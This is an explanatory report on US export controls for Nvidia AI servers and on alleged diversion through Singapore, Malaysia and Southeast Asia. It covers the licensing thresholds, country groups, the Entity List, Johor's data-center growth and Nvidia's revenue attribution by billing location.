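# Transshipment of AI servers through Singapore, Malaysia and Southeast Asia

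## The rules and the trade route

AI servers are the computers that companies use to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to send the most powerful ones, and the chips inside them, to China. For most of the next four years, sellers could ship the same machines to local buyers in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand without a license, and companies there bought a great many. Some of those servers are in the data centers named on the paperwork. In other cases, prosecutors in Singapore and the United States allege that the buyers gave false information about who would use them.

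Newspapers tend to use "transshipment" loosely for all of this trade. Moving goods through a third country is lawful in itself, and it is most of what the port of Singapore does. Whether anyone broke the law depends on what kind of server was shipped, who received it and what the buyer told the seller.

### From the chip plant to the data center

An AI server usually holds eight or more AI chips, and a maker such as Dell, Super Micro or Asus sells it as one unit. In the Southeast Asian cases the chips are nearly always Nvidia's. Nvidia's best data-center chips are modules that bolt onto a shared board, typically eight at a time, next to switching chips that let all eight exchange data at high speed. The board needs a matching chassis, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia's own eight-chip machine, the DGX H100, weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts. A buyer with eight loose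 modules would have to find the other parts and would have no warranty. Nvidia also makes versions that plug in like a gaming card, and people do trade loose cards, but for serious computing buyers normally choose a server.

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factory, so TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them and invoices Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips, often already mounted on the eight-chip board, to a server maker and invoices it. The server maker builds the machine, frequently through a Taiwanese assembler such as Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron, and invoices whoever placed the order. Large cloud companies may order directly, while smaller buyers commonly go through a distributor or reseller, which adds its margin and issues its own invoice. A single server may therefore involve four invoices, and Nvidia's names the server maker rather than the end user.

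The data center's operator tells the reseller where the servers will be used and who the end user is, meaning the organization that will hold and use them. The operator usually does this in a signed statement, and the reseller passes the information up to the server maker. Under US law, whoever sends the goods is responsible for getting a license, and so is anyone who later sends them on.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 rule that underlies much of the present system, requires exporters to print the control classification of an advanced chip or server on the commercial invoice. (The bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules.) A reseller in Singapore can therefore hardly claim not to know what it has bought. The rule also provides a model certificate that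 any company in the chain can give its suppliers or customers, stating whether US rules cover the item. Neither document proves who the end user is, so the whole chain relies on what the last buyer wrote unless someone checks in person. The US government receives an electronic filing when a server leaves an American port, but not when one is flown directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

US law still applies to that second server. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover American goods even after they leave the country, as well as certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software. Nvidia's chips are in the latter group because they are made in Taiwan with American tools and design software.

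### Export, re-export, transshipment, diversion

Suppose a Malaysian company orders a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips for its data center in Johor. Shipping the server directly from a plant in California is an export. If the server first goes from California to a warehouse in Taiwan, the shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia is a re-export, which is the movement of goods covered by US rules from one foreign country to another.

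A crate of AI servers flown through Singapore is in transit if it stays on the plane, and is transshipped if handlers unload it and put it on a truck to Johor. Neither changes its legal destination, because US rules treat goods passing through a country as an export to the place where they are bound. A crate bound for Johor is therefore an export to Malaysia, while one bound for Shenzhen needs any license required for exports to China.

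Diversion means sending controlled goods to a user or place other than the one declared or permitted. If the Malaysian company told the maker that the server would stay in Johor and then ships it to Shenzhen, the company has diverted it. The company could also divert the server without moving it, by handing it over to the local subsidiary of a Chinese group. Under the EAR, this is an in-country transfer, and it can require a license just as shipping the server to Shenzhen does. Because the server crosses no border, the transfer would not appear in customs statistics.

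### The performance threshold

The October 2022 rule added two entries to the US control list, 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A chip fell under 3A090 if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, and sold them lawfully in China for about a year.

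The 2023 rule closed that opening by dropping the link speed and keeping the arithmetic. As the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2023) summarized it, the rule retained the licensing requirement for all of China, Hong Kong included, and changed the parameters that decide which chips need a license. The score now has the name total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

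MacTOPS is how many trillions of times per second the chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count that step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting score counts. The speed used must be the one for dense matrices, whereas Nvidia's brochures often list a figure twice as high, for matrices in which many entries are zero.

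For the H200, the dense speed at 16 bits is about 989 trillion operations a second, or 494.7 trillion multiply-and-add steps. So:

TPP = 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830

That is more than three times the threshold. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score is the same. The same calculation gives the A800 a score of 4,992, which is why it was legal in China under the first rule and controlled under the second.

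The 2023 rule also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters, because a seller could try to get around a per-chip limit by offering many small chips. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is controlled at the upper level if its density reaches 5.92, and a lower level covers some data-center chips with lower densities. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 put it narrowly outside both levels, but the US government imposed a license requirement on it in April 2025. Gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 stay outside the entry if Nvidia does not market them for data centers.

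A controlled chip remains controlled when it is put into a server. The Bureau of Industry and Security added matching lines to nine other entries of the control list, so a machine that falls under another heading, such as encryption equipment, carries the same restriction.

### Country groups and the headquarters test

In October 2022 the license requirement for these chips covered only China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. The October 2023 rule extended the requirement to three country groups already defined in the EAR: D:1 for national security concerns, D:4 for missile technology concerns, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. From 17 November 2023, sending a controlled chip or server to any country in these groups required a license, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of more trusted partners.

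Vietnam was in D:1 in 2023, so a server shipped there needed a license. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were in none of the three D groups, so a server for a local company in those countries needed no license. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau because of the risk of diversion to China. But it chose the additional countries from lists drawn up for other purposes, and a country's place on a missile list is a poor guide to whether its resellers will send servers on to China.

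Vietnam has asked the United States to move it out of the restricted country groups. Such a move would change how the export rules apply to Vietnam, even without a new chip rule. Each shipment is subject to the group list in force on that day.

The 2023 rule also introduced the headquarters test. A seller needs a license for a controlled chip or server anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that the goods are for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that Chinese companies could otherwise set up data centers abroad and keep training their models there. The table gives the result for a server full of H200-class chips.

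| Buyer | Under the October 2022 rule | From 17 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Company in China | License | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Local company in Vietnam (Group D:1) | No license | License, with a presumption of approval |
| Local company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | No license | No license |
| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | No license | License, with a presumption of denial |

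Under the rules in the last two rows, two companies in the same Johor business park could order the same server, and the seller would need a license for only one of them because of who owned it. A seller learns about ownership mostly by asking. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot ignore warning signs. But a buyer that lied convincingly about its ownership could still get a server it had no right to, without anyone at the seller breaking the rule. The test also covered who received the hardware, but largely left open who could rent time on it.

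Some exporters came to doubt whether the headquarters test still applied. The diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses worldwide, had moved the test to another part of the regulations, and in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce that rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the test had applied since November 2023 and still did, including to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

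The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has since added a license requirement for local buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except those that are American-owned. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and restores the earlier requirements for the D groups, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The table is the better guide for shipments before that date.

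### What China may buy

China can lawfully buy some of Nvidia's controlled chips, but every purchase requires a US license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at about 15,830 and 4,800, is below both limits, and weaker chips can also qualify. The B200, Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, exceeds both at about 36,000 and 8,000, so applications to send it to China still face a presumption of denial.

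The conditions limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users of the chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.

The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. License applications to send H200s from Malaysia to China, or to a Chinese company's data center in Johor, still face a presumption of denial. Alibaba may therefore get a license for H200s in Hangzhou but should expect a refusal for the same chips in Malaysia. The licensed trade also does not legalize shipments through Southeast Asia. The lawful route runs from Taiwan to the United States, where the chips incur a 25 per cent tariff, and then to China.

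Beijing also controls imports of these chips. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) cited House committee records of US approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under licenses that China grants one by one. Each company reportedly had US approval for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

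Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and had no current plans to resume shipments. Kress gave no reason for the halt. Reuters had also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. Sales of $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, a fraction of what an H200 costs, so either most of the stock comes from other quarters or other sellers, or the count is too high. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips have already reached China.

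As of early December 2026, a Chinese company with approvals from both governments may buy H200s and weaker chips, but in practice it cannot expect to get any Blackwell chips. The approvals do not guarantee that Nvidia will ship it an H200.

### What an Entity List entry does

The rules described so far depend on the product, the destination and the buyer's parent company. The Entity List applies to companies by name. A seller needs a license to send a listed company any goods its entry covers, which for most entries means everything subject to the EAR, including an ordinary American laptop. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) states that the requirement applies whenever the listed company is a party to the transaction, that most license exceptions are unavailable, and that the usual review policy is a presumption of denial. A listing does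 not freeze the company's assets or require it to return servers it already owns.

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies go on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. No court hears the case beforehand, so a listing alerts exporters to the US government's suspicions but does not prove an offence.

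The September 2025 additions show the sort of conduct that leads to a listing. The committee listed an Indian trading company for diverting goods to Russia and for evasive behavior that kept American officials from making end-use checks, which are visits to verify that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. It also listed two Chinese companies for acquiring chipmaking equipment for two subsidiaries of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Those subsidiaries were already on the list and could not buy the equipment themselves without a license. One new entry, for the Hong Kong arm of Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, was listed under Singapore.

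The SMIC case points to the list's weakness: an unlisted company can buy for a listed one until somebody notices. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to address this by extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended that extension for a year, starting in November 2025.

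## Why Southeast Asia became a conduit

The US rules gave Chinese companies a reason to look for AI servers abroad, but they do not explain why so much of the trade ran through Singapore and Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from it. A local company in Brazil, for example, could also buy controlled servers without a license until November 2026. Singapore and Johor also offered a busy port, quick company registration, Chinese customers, and local law that does not copy the US controls. Singapore was short of data center space, while Johor had cheap land and electricity. Not all of these factors explain why servers were sent on to China, since cheap electricity matters to a company that runs servers in Johor but not to one that ships them to Shenzhen.

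### Freight and company registration

Most of Singapore's non-oil exports are goods made elsewhere. SingStat's *Singapore's Trade* puts non-oil re-exports at S$453.1 billion in 2025, compared with S$182.0 billion for non-oil exports of local origin. Machinery and transport equipment, a category that includes electronics, made up 80.3 per cent of the re-exports. Diverted servers worth US$1 billion would be about a third of one per cent of that category, too little to stand out in the totals.

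The electronics trade is also growing fast. Enterprise Singapore's *Monthly Trade Report* (2026) shows re-exports of integrated circuits up 78.9 per cent in June 2026 from a year earlier, and one group of computer peripherals up 430.7 per cent. Total non-oil re-exports to Thailand more than tripled, and those to Hong Kong rose 54.2 per cent. Worldwide demand for AI hardware would produce figures like these even without smuggling.

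Singapore's customs rules make transit cheap for honest and dishonest shippers alike. Goods can wait in the country's free trade zones with duty and sales tax suspended, as Singapore Customs' *Depositing Goods in Free Trade Zones Pending Transhipment* explains. Under the rules in Singapore Customs' *Types of Transhipment and Movement Permits*, a company needs no permit to transship goods within one zone unless Singapore classes them as controlled, and a US license requirement does not by itself put a server in that category. Trucking any goods from a zone to the land border with Johor does require a permit. But these rules do little to explain why anyone would build a data center nearby.

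Registering a company is easy too. According to *Choosing company directors & other key officers*, published by ACRA, the national company registry, a company needs at least one director who ordinarily lives in Singapore, and a secretary within six months. you.co's *Company Incorporation Singapore* (2026), a commercial guide, puts the registry fees at S$315 and the minimum share capital at S$1, and reports that most applications are approved within minutes. Foreign founders must file through a registered agent. If they know nobody in Singapore, they can pay a resident to serve as a nominee director, which brings the first year's costs to several thousand dollars, compared with hundreds of thousands for a single eight-chip server.

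The agents are supposed to verify the information they file, but these checks can fail. Singapore Law Watch's *Clear guidelines, checks on foreigners registering firms in S'pore* describes a Singaporean who said he did not know that someone had used his identity details to register four companies, all set up by foreigners. The case did not involve chips, but it is relevant to the headquarters test because a month-old Singapore company with a resident director looks local on paper, regardless of who funded it.

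Most foreign companies have ordinary reasons for a Singapore office. Minister Tan See Leng told parliament that global groups commonly centralize billing in a hub and have the goods delivered elsewhere (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, 2025). This convenient practice also gives cover to unlawful buyers, because a server maker that gets such orders every week has no reason to be surprised when an unfamiliar Singapore company orders machines for Malaysia.

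### Singapore's pause and the rise of Johor

In 2019 the Singapore government told the data center industry that it would temporarily stop releasing state land for new data centers, and would also stop their development on state land already in use. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) gives the reason. Over the previous five years the government had approved 14 data centers on industrial state land with a combined capacity of 768 megawatts (MW), up from 307 MW in the five years before that, and it was worried about their use of water and electricity. (The industry measures a data center by the power available to its computers, not counting cooling.)

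The pause ended in 2022, but Singapore has released new capacity sparingly since. A first call for proposals opened that July and drew more than 20. *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2023), from the government's Economic Development Board (EDB), announced a year later that Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance would share about 80 MW. The second call ended on 21 August 2026 with 50 MW for each of four operators, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). The two calls total about 280 MW, little more than a third of what the government approved in the five years that had alarmed it.

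Johor took much of the demand that Singapore turned away. It had just 10 MW of data centre capacity at the start of 2021, according to the research firm DC Byte (cited in w.media's *Johor*), while Singapore had about 1,000 MW that year (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, 2022). By January 2025, DC Byte (2025) counted nearly 400 MW in operation in Johor. More recent figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank put the two places almost level (TechRepublic, *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*, 2026), and Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026* (2026) projects a wide lead for Johor in 2027.

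| Date | Johor, MW in operation | Singapore, MW in operation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 (start of year) | About 1,000 | w.media; Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry |
| January 2025 | Nearly 400 | 1,072 | DC Byte |
| August 2026 | 1,110 | 1,118 | TechRepublic |
| 2027 (forecast) | 1,740 | 1,154 | Knight Frank |

Estimates of Johor's data centre capacity vary between firms. In July 2026 the consultancy JLL expected it to grow eightfold to 7,000 MW, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), which implies only about 875 MW at the time. Planned capacity is much less certain than capacity in operation. DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) put Johor's total at 5,775 MW in mid-2025, of which 487 MW was running and 324 MW was under construction. Early-stage plans made up 60 per cent of the total.

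US export controls probably did not create the boom. Singapore's pause came three years before the first chip rule, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was already opening its first Johor site in 2022. But nearly all of Johor's capacity has come into use since then, during a worldwide rush for AI computing, so the pause better explains why building started in Johor than why so much was built.

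Singapore's pause on new data centers made smuggling easier to hide, though it gave nobody a reason to smuggle. At 10 kilowatts each, 1,000 eight-chip servers would have used all of Johor's data center capacity at the start of 2021, and any salesperson should have questioned such an order. In August 2026 the same order would have needed less than 1 per cent of the state's capacity. A buyer could also name as the destination one of the many sites that were still only planned.

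### Land, power and taxes

Building a data center in Singapore costs US$14.53 per watt, second only to Tokyo, according to 2025 figures from the consultancy Turner & Townsend cited in Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026). At that price, a 50 MW data center costs about US$727 million, excluding servers. Alex Liew, chairman of the Malaysian technology trade association PIKOM, said in The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (2025) that running costs are 30 per cent lower in Malaysia than in Singapore.

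Malaysia had the lowest average electricity price of Southeast Asia's five main economies in 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, an economic research office for Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. New data center companies in Malaysia can deduct 60 or 100 per cent of their capital spending as a tax allowance, or choose an income tax rate of 10 or 15 per cent. Johor borders Singapore, so its data centers can use Singapore's undersea cables and call on its engineers for urgent work.

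Price and location were not enough on their own to attract data centres. The Indonesian island of Batam is also close to Singapore and has spare land, yet DC Byte counted only 8 MW of capacity in operation there in mid-2025. AMRO credits Malaysia with a more systematic approval process than Indonesia, Thailand or Vietnam, and with greater investor confidence in its legal enforcement.

The price advantage has since shrunk somewhat. AMRO estimated that a July 2025 tariff change could raise data centers' electricity bills by 10 to 14 per cent. Johor also rejected around 30 per cent of data center applications between June and October 2024, mostly because operators could not show that they would use resources sustainably, and in late 2025 it banned the two most water-intensive kinds of data center. In February 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the federal government had been limiting approvals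 of non-AI data centers for one to two years, while AI projects kept their priority.

All this is good evidence about lawful data centers but not about diversion, because a low electricity tariff benefits only someone who intends to run the machines in Malaysia. If anything, cheap power is a reason to leave a server there and let the Chinese customer log in remotely.

### Chinese money and customers

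Chinese companies were among the first big customers for Johor's data centers. A property researcher told The Edge Singapore that ByteDance and Sea Group, a Singapore internet company, took most of the state's first 200 MW of capacity, in buildings made to their specifications. Tencent and Alibaba have also invested in the state. Bridge Data Centres was the largest operator in Malaysia at the end of 2024, with 32 per cent of built capacity. BeBeez, a business news site, describes it as a subsidiary of ChinData, a Chinese data center group backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital.

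Joe Gao, a board member of an investment firm specializing in Chinese AI businesses, told The Star that Chinese companies are the main clients of data centers in Malaysia and its neighbors. Many came to store data from their overseas shopping and video services. By April 2025, Liew said, they were mainly looking for places to train AI models and store the resulting data. AMRO says American and Chinese investors see Malaysia as neutral ground.

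A nearby supply of Chinese engineers probably matters less than it might seem. AMRO estimates that most data centers have only 30 to 50 permanent jobs once they are running. Model developers can work remotely from Beijing.

Chinese demand helps explain both lawful growth and diversion. A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia with no hope of a US license could lawfully rent time on someone else's servers, or have someone buy servers for it under a false description. Gao was referring to renting when he said that Chinese companies could still get computing power "through local channels", and he warned that Washington might end this option.

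### Local law and the comparison with Hong Kong

Singapore enforces export control lists agreed on by groups of countries, but these lists do not include the American chip rules. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025) says that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, though it expects companies to take them into account and does not condone using Singapore to evade them. In the same debate, foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan said that 200 countries could each issue such measures and that Singapore need not enforce them all. Singapore does punish false declarations, and Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship US AI chips since July 2025.

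Southeast Asian countries do not copy the American chip rules, which lowers the risk for someone who wants to send servers on to China. But most other countries do not copy them either, so this cannot be the main reason for choosing Southeast Asia.

Hong Kong is a clearer example of how much legal status mattered. It is also a free port with low taxes and quick company registration, and it is much closer to Chinese buyers. But the United States stopped treating it as separate from China for export controls in December 2020, so the chip rules covered Hong Kong from their first day, while resellers in Singapore could keep buying for permitted users without a license for another four years.

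Singapore had a better legal status than Hong Kong, but its data center capacity grew about as slowly because it rationed land and power. Capacity in mature markets such as these two grew by about 6 to 8 per cent in 2025, while Johor's grew by 53 per cent, according to figures from the property firm CBRE in w.media's *Malaysia and India top growth as power availability redraws data center footprint* (2026). Johor had land and power as well as the legal status. Resellers who never meant to run the servers needed only the legal status.

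### A computing market or a passage to China

People in the industry mostly describe the region as a real computing market. DC Byte calls Johor a mature location that has outgrown its role as an overflow for Singapore. Yeoh Keong Hann, an executive at the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, told The Star that he expected many clients at YTL's Johor campus to pool demand from across Southeast Asia. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have committed money to Malaysia. Hsiao (2026) reported in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* that seven banks had put up another 15 billion ringgit for the Singapore-based developer DayOne, bringing the total to about US$7.3 billion.

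Others see the region mainly as a passage to China. Gao said that Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand have limited demand of their own for so much high-end computing, which makes Chinese customers crucial to the business. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the US House committee on China, were worried about the hardware itself. In January 2025 they urged the White House to impose strict licensing on countries such as Singapore unless those countries cracked down on transshipment to China.

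Electricity figures support the industry on one point, that at least some of Malaysia's data centers are operating. TechRepublic reports that projects with supply contracts were using 405 MW at the end of 2024, more than empty buildings would use. The same projects had contracted for 5.9 GW, so most of the expansion was still to come. Johor's vacancy rate of 0.7 per cent in 2026, compared with more than 20 per cent in Jakarta and Bangkok, also suggests that tenants want the space.

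Gao's account of the customers and the industry's account of the buildings are compatible and probably both right, since a server in Johor can draw Malaysian power while running jobs all day for a company in Beijing. The congressmen's suspicion is harder to test with power figures. If 1,000 servers meant for Johor had gone to China instead, the state's data centers would be using about 10 MW less than expected, which is too little to notice in a total of 1,110 MW.

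## Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue

Much of the early suspicion about Singapore came from Nvidia's accounts. In the year to January 2025, the company attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, a city-state of about six million people. That was more than it attributed to Taiwan or China. Some US lawmakers took this as a sign of smuggling. Nvidia and the Singapore government said the figure reflects where customers are invoiced. The evidence mostly supports this explanation, so the figure is a poor measure of how many servers were diverted.

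### The figures by year

Nvidia's financial years end in late January. The first three rows of the table come from Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report for the year to January 2025, and the last row comes from its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to July 2025.

| Period | Total revenue | Billed to Singapore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2023 | $27.0 billion | $2.3 billion | 8% |
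| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $6.8 billion | 11% |
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $23.7 billion | 18% |
| Six months to July 2025 | $90.8 billion | About $19 billion | 21% |

Only the United States accounted for more of Nvidia's revenue than Singapore in the year to January 2025, with $61.3 billion, according to Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site. Taiwan accounted for $20.6 billion, and China, including Hong Kong, for $17.1 billion.

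Nvidia said in the annual report that it assigned revenue to countries by the customer's billing location, and that the end customer and the place of delivery could be elsewhere. It wrote that customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing, while the products are "almost always shipped elsewhere". Shipments to Singapore were less than 2 per cent of the year's revenue.

Revenue billed to Singapore grew about tenfold in two years, while Nvidia's total revenue grew less than fivefold. The growth began just after the first chip rule of October 2022, which looks suspicious, but a change in Nvidia's business could also explain some of it. Nearly all of the company's growth in those two years came from data-center hardware, which already outsold gaming cards, and companies that buy or build AI servers in bulk tend to have a purchasing office in Singapore. Some of the Singapore revenue still comes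 from gaming, according to the hardware news site Wccftech, because card makers such as Zotac and Inno3D operate there. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August 2025 that US-based customers accounted for more than 99 per cent of the data-center computing revenue billed to Singapore.

A rough calculation independently supports Nvidia's account. If an eight-chip server contains about $250,000 worth of Nvidia parts, $23.7 billion would buy the parts for about 95,000 servers. At 10 kW each, they would draw about 950 MW, nearly as much as all of Singapore's data centers could supply in January 2025. Some of the revenue came from gaming cards and other products, which lowers the number of servers, but even half as many would need about six times the new data center capacity that Singapore awarded in 2023, so most of the hardware must have gone elsewhere.

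### One order and its paperwork

Suppose an American server maker buys through a subsidiary in Singapore. A company in Johor orders 100 servers from the subsidiary at $300,000 each. The subsidiary buys 100 eight-chip boards from Nvidia at $250,000 each, and Nvidia invoices it for $25 million. Nvidia delivers the boards to an assembler in Taiwan, which builds the servers and flies them straight to Malaysia. The subsidiary then invoices the Johor company for $30 million. These prices are invented but of the right order of magnitude.

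| Record | What the order adds |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue by billing location | $25 million for Singapore |
| Nvidia's revenue by customer headquarters | $25 million for the United States |
| Nvidia's own deliveries | 100 boards to Taiwan |
| Taiwan's export statistics | Servers worth about $30 million, to Malaysia |
| Singapore's import statistics | Nothing |

None of the hardware has been in Singapore, and nobody has broken a rule. If the Johor company had lied about the end user and sent the servers on to Shenzhen, every line of the table would be the same, and Nvidia's Singapore figure would still include the $25 million. A large Singapore figure therefore cannot be evidence that the servers stayed in Johor or that they were sent on.

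The figure can also exclude servers that pass through Singapore. If a server maker pays Nvidia from California, then sells and ships the finished machines to a reseller in Singapore, Nvidia books the revenue under the United States. The resellers in the criminal cases mostly bought from server makers, so their addresses did not affect where Nvidia recorded the sale.

### The letter after DeepSeek's release

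On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American models then available. Many people in Washington wondered where DeepSeek had got its chips. Nine days later John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, with several requests for the administration's review of export controls.

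They asked Waltz to consider restricting the H20 and to look for ways to strengthen controls on shipments through third countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore. They noted that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, even though Nvidia had disclosed that most of "these shipments" went to users elsewhere. On this basis, they called for strict licensing.

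The congressmen treated the gap between billing and delivery as suspicious in itself, but centralized invoicing would produce such a gap. They also left out the statement in Nvidia's report for that quarter that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant". Hardware that never entered Singapore cannot have been transshipped there. Their complaint about DeepSeek did not depend on smuggling either, because Nvidia had lawfully sold both chips they named, the H800 and the H20, in China.

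Nvidia replied that its filings report where it bills customers, many of whom use Singapore companies to buy products bound for the United States and other Western countries. Singapore's trade ministry responded on 1 February. According to Digital Policy Alert's *MTI statement on whether DeepSeek acquired US export-controlled Nvidia chips* (2025), the ministry repeated Nvidia's assurance that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. The ministry also said it expected American companies to comply with US export controls and Singapore law.

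The US government later required licenses for the H20 and for local buyers in Singapore, which was much of what the congressmen wanted.

### The answer in parliament

By 18 February 2025, Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry had made its own checks. According to the ministry, Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Most of these deliveries were for large companies and the Singapore government. Tan understood that the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no physical shipment into the country.

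Heijmans (2025), reporting for Bloomberg, dated the figure to the three months ending in October 2024, the same quarter as the congressmen's 22 per cent. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan added that the users in Singapore included large cloud companies. He also ruled out local manufacturing as an explanation, since Singapore's factories do not make high-end AI chips.

Jamus Lim, an opposition member, was not satisfied and told the house that Nvidia had booked $91 billion in nine months, including around $7 billion from Singapore, which Lim put at about 20 per cent. In fact, $7 billion is less than 8 per cent of $91 billion, but the transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry shows no correction. Lim had apparently compared one quarter's revenue from Singapore with nine months' revenue from everywhere. Singapore's total for the nine months was about $17.4 billion, or 19 per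 cent, so Lim's percentage was roughly right. Lim did not allege fraud and thought the figure resulted from legitimate accounting, but worried that it would provoke a reaction from Washington, as it already had.

Tan's "less than 1 per cent" and Nvidia's "less than 2 per cent" are compatible, because both are upper limits and Tan was describing one quarter while Nvidia was describing the whole year. One per cent of the quarter's $35.1 billion revenue is $351 million, and 2 per cent of the year's $130.5 billion is $2.6 billion. If Nvidia chose 2 per cent because the true share for the year was above 1 per cent, Singapore's share must have been above 1 per cent in at least one of the other three quarters.

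Nvidia and the Singapore government may also have counted different things. Nvidia knows where it sends its own chips and boards, but a server maker may deliver the finished machine to another country. Singapore's customs officers can record a finished server when it arrives, whoever built it. Tan did not say whether the 1 per cent included servers from companies such as Dell and Super Micro. If it covered only what Nvidia itself delivered, more Nvidia hardware could have entered Singapore than the ministers' answer suggests.

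Even 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue is a lot of hardware. At $250,000 of Nvidia parts per server, $351 million would buy about 1,400 servers with some 11,000 chips in a single quarter. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. A smuggler could have moved several times that many chips through Singapore without pushing deliveries there above 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, 1 per cent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue would have been more than $1.1 billion. Tan promised to investigate companies that used deception to evade controls, and by the end of the month police had arrested several people over servers bought by Singapore companies.

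### From billing address to headquarters

Singapore no longer appears in Nvidia's geographic table. In the quarter ending October 2025, Nvidia began assigning revenue to the country where the customer is headquartered, according to *Segment Information*, a note to its annual report for the year ending January 2026. Revenue from the American server maker in the example is now assigned to the United States, whichever office pays.

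The latest quarterly breakdown used in this report covers the three months to 26 July 2026. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $60.1 billion from customers based in the United States, $27.0 billion from Taiwan, $7.9 billion from China including Hong Kong, and $1.3 billion from all other countries. It did not list Singapore separately, so customers with headquarters there accounted for at most 1.3 per cent of the $96.2 billion total.

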